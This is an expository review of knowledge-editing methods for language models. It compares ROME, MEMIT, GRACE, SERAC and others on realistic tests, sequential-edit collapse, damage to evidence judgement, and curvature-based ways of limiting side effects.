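Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly. The usual test of success feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it generates each new one, and cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. In the more realistic test, the model generated its own answer until it stopped naturally, and another language model judged the result. These are some of the figures for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

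| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | Same edit, question reworded | After 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers still correct after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 61.1% | 56.0% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

The last three columns also use the realistic test. Across all six methods, the average success of a single edit was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual test. Edited models often gave the right answer and then added repetition or false statements. Letting a ROME-edited Llama 3 model finish its answer lowered its success from 95.4% to 47.8%.

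GRACE stores edits in an external module instead of changing the original weights, which explains its perfect score on unrelated answers. Its higher score on reworded questions probably doesn't come from its edits carrying over to new wordings, since the unedited model may have been able to answer some of those questions.

The 1,000 edits were applied one at a time, which puts MEMIT at a disadvantage because it can write facts in batches. MEMIT did better on Llama 3 when all the edits were applied in a single batch, but no method or batch size reached 30% success after 1,000 edits. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 facts, later batches quickly disrupted the first, and new edits also became less effective.

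Some methods decline less than others as edits accumulate. In *UniEdit* (2025), ROME declined most and AlphaEdit declined less. The most robust methods were GRACE and SERAC, which retrieve stored edits when they seem relevant. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports a newer method that outperformed AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits and beat all its competitors on five measures after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. A collapse by 1,000 edits is therefore not inevitable. However, EvoEdit's main results come from the standard benchmarks, CounterFact and ZsRE, and Yang and colleagues found that the usual way of scoring those benchmarks greatly overstated the success of earlier methods.

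A factual edit should also change the answers to questions that depend on the fact. An edit that changes the UK prime minister, for example, should change the answer to "Who is married to the UK prime minister?" ROME solves for a change at one key, whereas *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains a model on stories that give new facts a context, then tests it on questions that require reasoning with those facts. Stories worked better than isolated statements for every data set and training method in the comparison. Over five successive batches of edits, performance on earlier batches declined modestly, and the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not fall.

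### Damage that the usual tests miss

An edited model can lose abilities that tests of success, rewording and locality do not measure. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Anand tested it on 174 facts that the model had learned and that none of the edits concerned. For each fact, Anand showed the model a passage and compared the probabilities it gave to the learned answer and to a competing one. Some passages supported the learned answer, while others contained a genuine update or a false claim.

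A model that judges evidence well should make few mistakes when it strongly prefers one of the two answers. Anand ranked the decisions by the strength of that preference, calculated the error rate at each cut-off from the most confident decisions alone to the full set, and averaged these rates. If this average rises, confidence has become a worse guide to accuracy.

| Change to the weights | MMLU score | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
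|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.164 |

The cautious LoRA edits left the MMLU score unchanged but harmed the model's judgement of evidence about twenty times as much as random noise did. They also nearly tripled perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so they damaged the model in other ways too. However, random noise strong enough to raise perplexity to 25.97 and cut the MMLU score to 37.25% still harmed the model's judgement of evidence less (0.088) than the LoRA edits did.

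The damage also appeared when the model answered questions using retrieved documents. The test was deliberately difficult, because every question came with some documents that were false or out of date. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT.

AlphaEdit's score of 27.5% is close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option exam. Two of the other four combinations of model and method also fell to chance. Measured edit success still stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. The usual measure of success only compares the probabilities of two candidate answers, so a model can pass it without being able to answer anything else. This may also be why MEMIT looks so much better in Anand's results than in Yang and colleagues', though Anand also used batches of 100 edits and a different model.

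MEMIT changed five matrices, and Anand tested the contributions of these changes by adding them back in different combinations. The full update reduced the spread of the model's preferences between the two answers by 38%. Each change alone altered the spread by at most 3%, and the five separate effects added up to only about 3%. Under the first-order rule, the effects of small separate changes add up. The gap between 3% and 38% suggests that 1,000 edits take the model well outside the range where that rule is accurate.

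### Curvature and side effects

Near a minimum, a weight change δ raises the loss by about ½·δᵀ·H·δ, where H is the Hessian, so the increase depends on the curvature in the direction of the edit. If H has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, the sharpness of the minimum (the largest eigenvalue) is 100, but a change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first eigenvector and by 0.00005 along the second.

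*CrispEdit* (2026) uses this difference to limit side effects. It defines a loss on examples of the abilities the edit should preserve, and projects the update onto directions in which that loss has low curvature. ROME's formula does something similar within one layer. Up to a constant factor, C is the Hessian of the average squared change in the layer's outputs at the stored keys, so multiplying by C⁻¹ gives more weight to low-curvature directions.

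Curvature can also help restore a model's refusal to produce harmful content, which fine-tuning often weakens. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models kept the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. They suggest that the safe behaviour had moved to less influential parts of weight space rather than disappearing. Their repair uses second derivatives to raise the loss on harmful text while preserving performance on the new task.

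Both methods use curvature to choose a weight change and take the model's flatness as given. They support avoiding sharp directions when editing, which is different from the claim that flatter models are easier to edit.

Anand's random-noise control is a reason to doubt that broader claim. The noise was as large as the LoRA edits in each layer, but it raised perplexity only from 9.80 to 9.90, while the edits raised it to 28.96. Average loss per token rose by 0.01 with the noise and by 1.08 with the edits. The model was therefore very flat in random directions, but this did not protect it from the edits. The trace of the Hessian reflects the average curvature over all directions, so it could easily miss high curvature in the few directions that an edit uses.

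Anand did not vary flatness either. A direct test would be to make the same edits to versions of one model that perform equally well but differ in flatness, then compare the side effects. This would require a measure of flatness that rescaling does not change.

### A region is not a concept

Region-based repairs are local because they confine a change to a small set of neighbouring inputs. A factual edit has to change the answers to a set of questions grouped by meaning. Yang and colleagues' examples include the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer Horacio Coppola. "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" should get the same answer, but it has different words in most positions. If the two questions also differ in token count, their input spaces have different dimensions, so no region can contain both. Replacing Stern's name with someone else's changes only a few tokens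 but calls for a different answer.

Black and colleagues point out that two pictures of cats can likewise be far apart in the input space, and that the network has to bring them together in later layers. An edit to a later layer can therefore reach more related inputs. ROME's key comes from the subject's name, so it should be similar in both questions about Stern. But "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" doesn't mention her, so the model doesn't produce her key while reading the question, even though the same fact answers it.

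GRACE applies a stored edit only when the model's activations are close to those produced by the original question. Yang and colleagues tested GRACE and ROME on Llama 3 with task instructions placed before the question. Even under the usual, lenient test, the instructions lowered GRACE's success from 99.8% to 41.2%, but lowered ROME's only from 98.5% to 93.0%. Like REASSURE's patches on foggy digits, GRACE's edits did not change other answers and hardly extended to new versions of the same problem.

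SERAC also stores its edits separately, but it did much better on related questions in *UniEdit*. *UniEdit* attributes this to SERAC's training on examples of edits, which helps it retrieve the right edit when a question is related to it in meaning.
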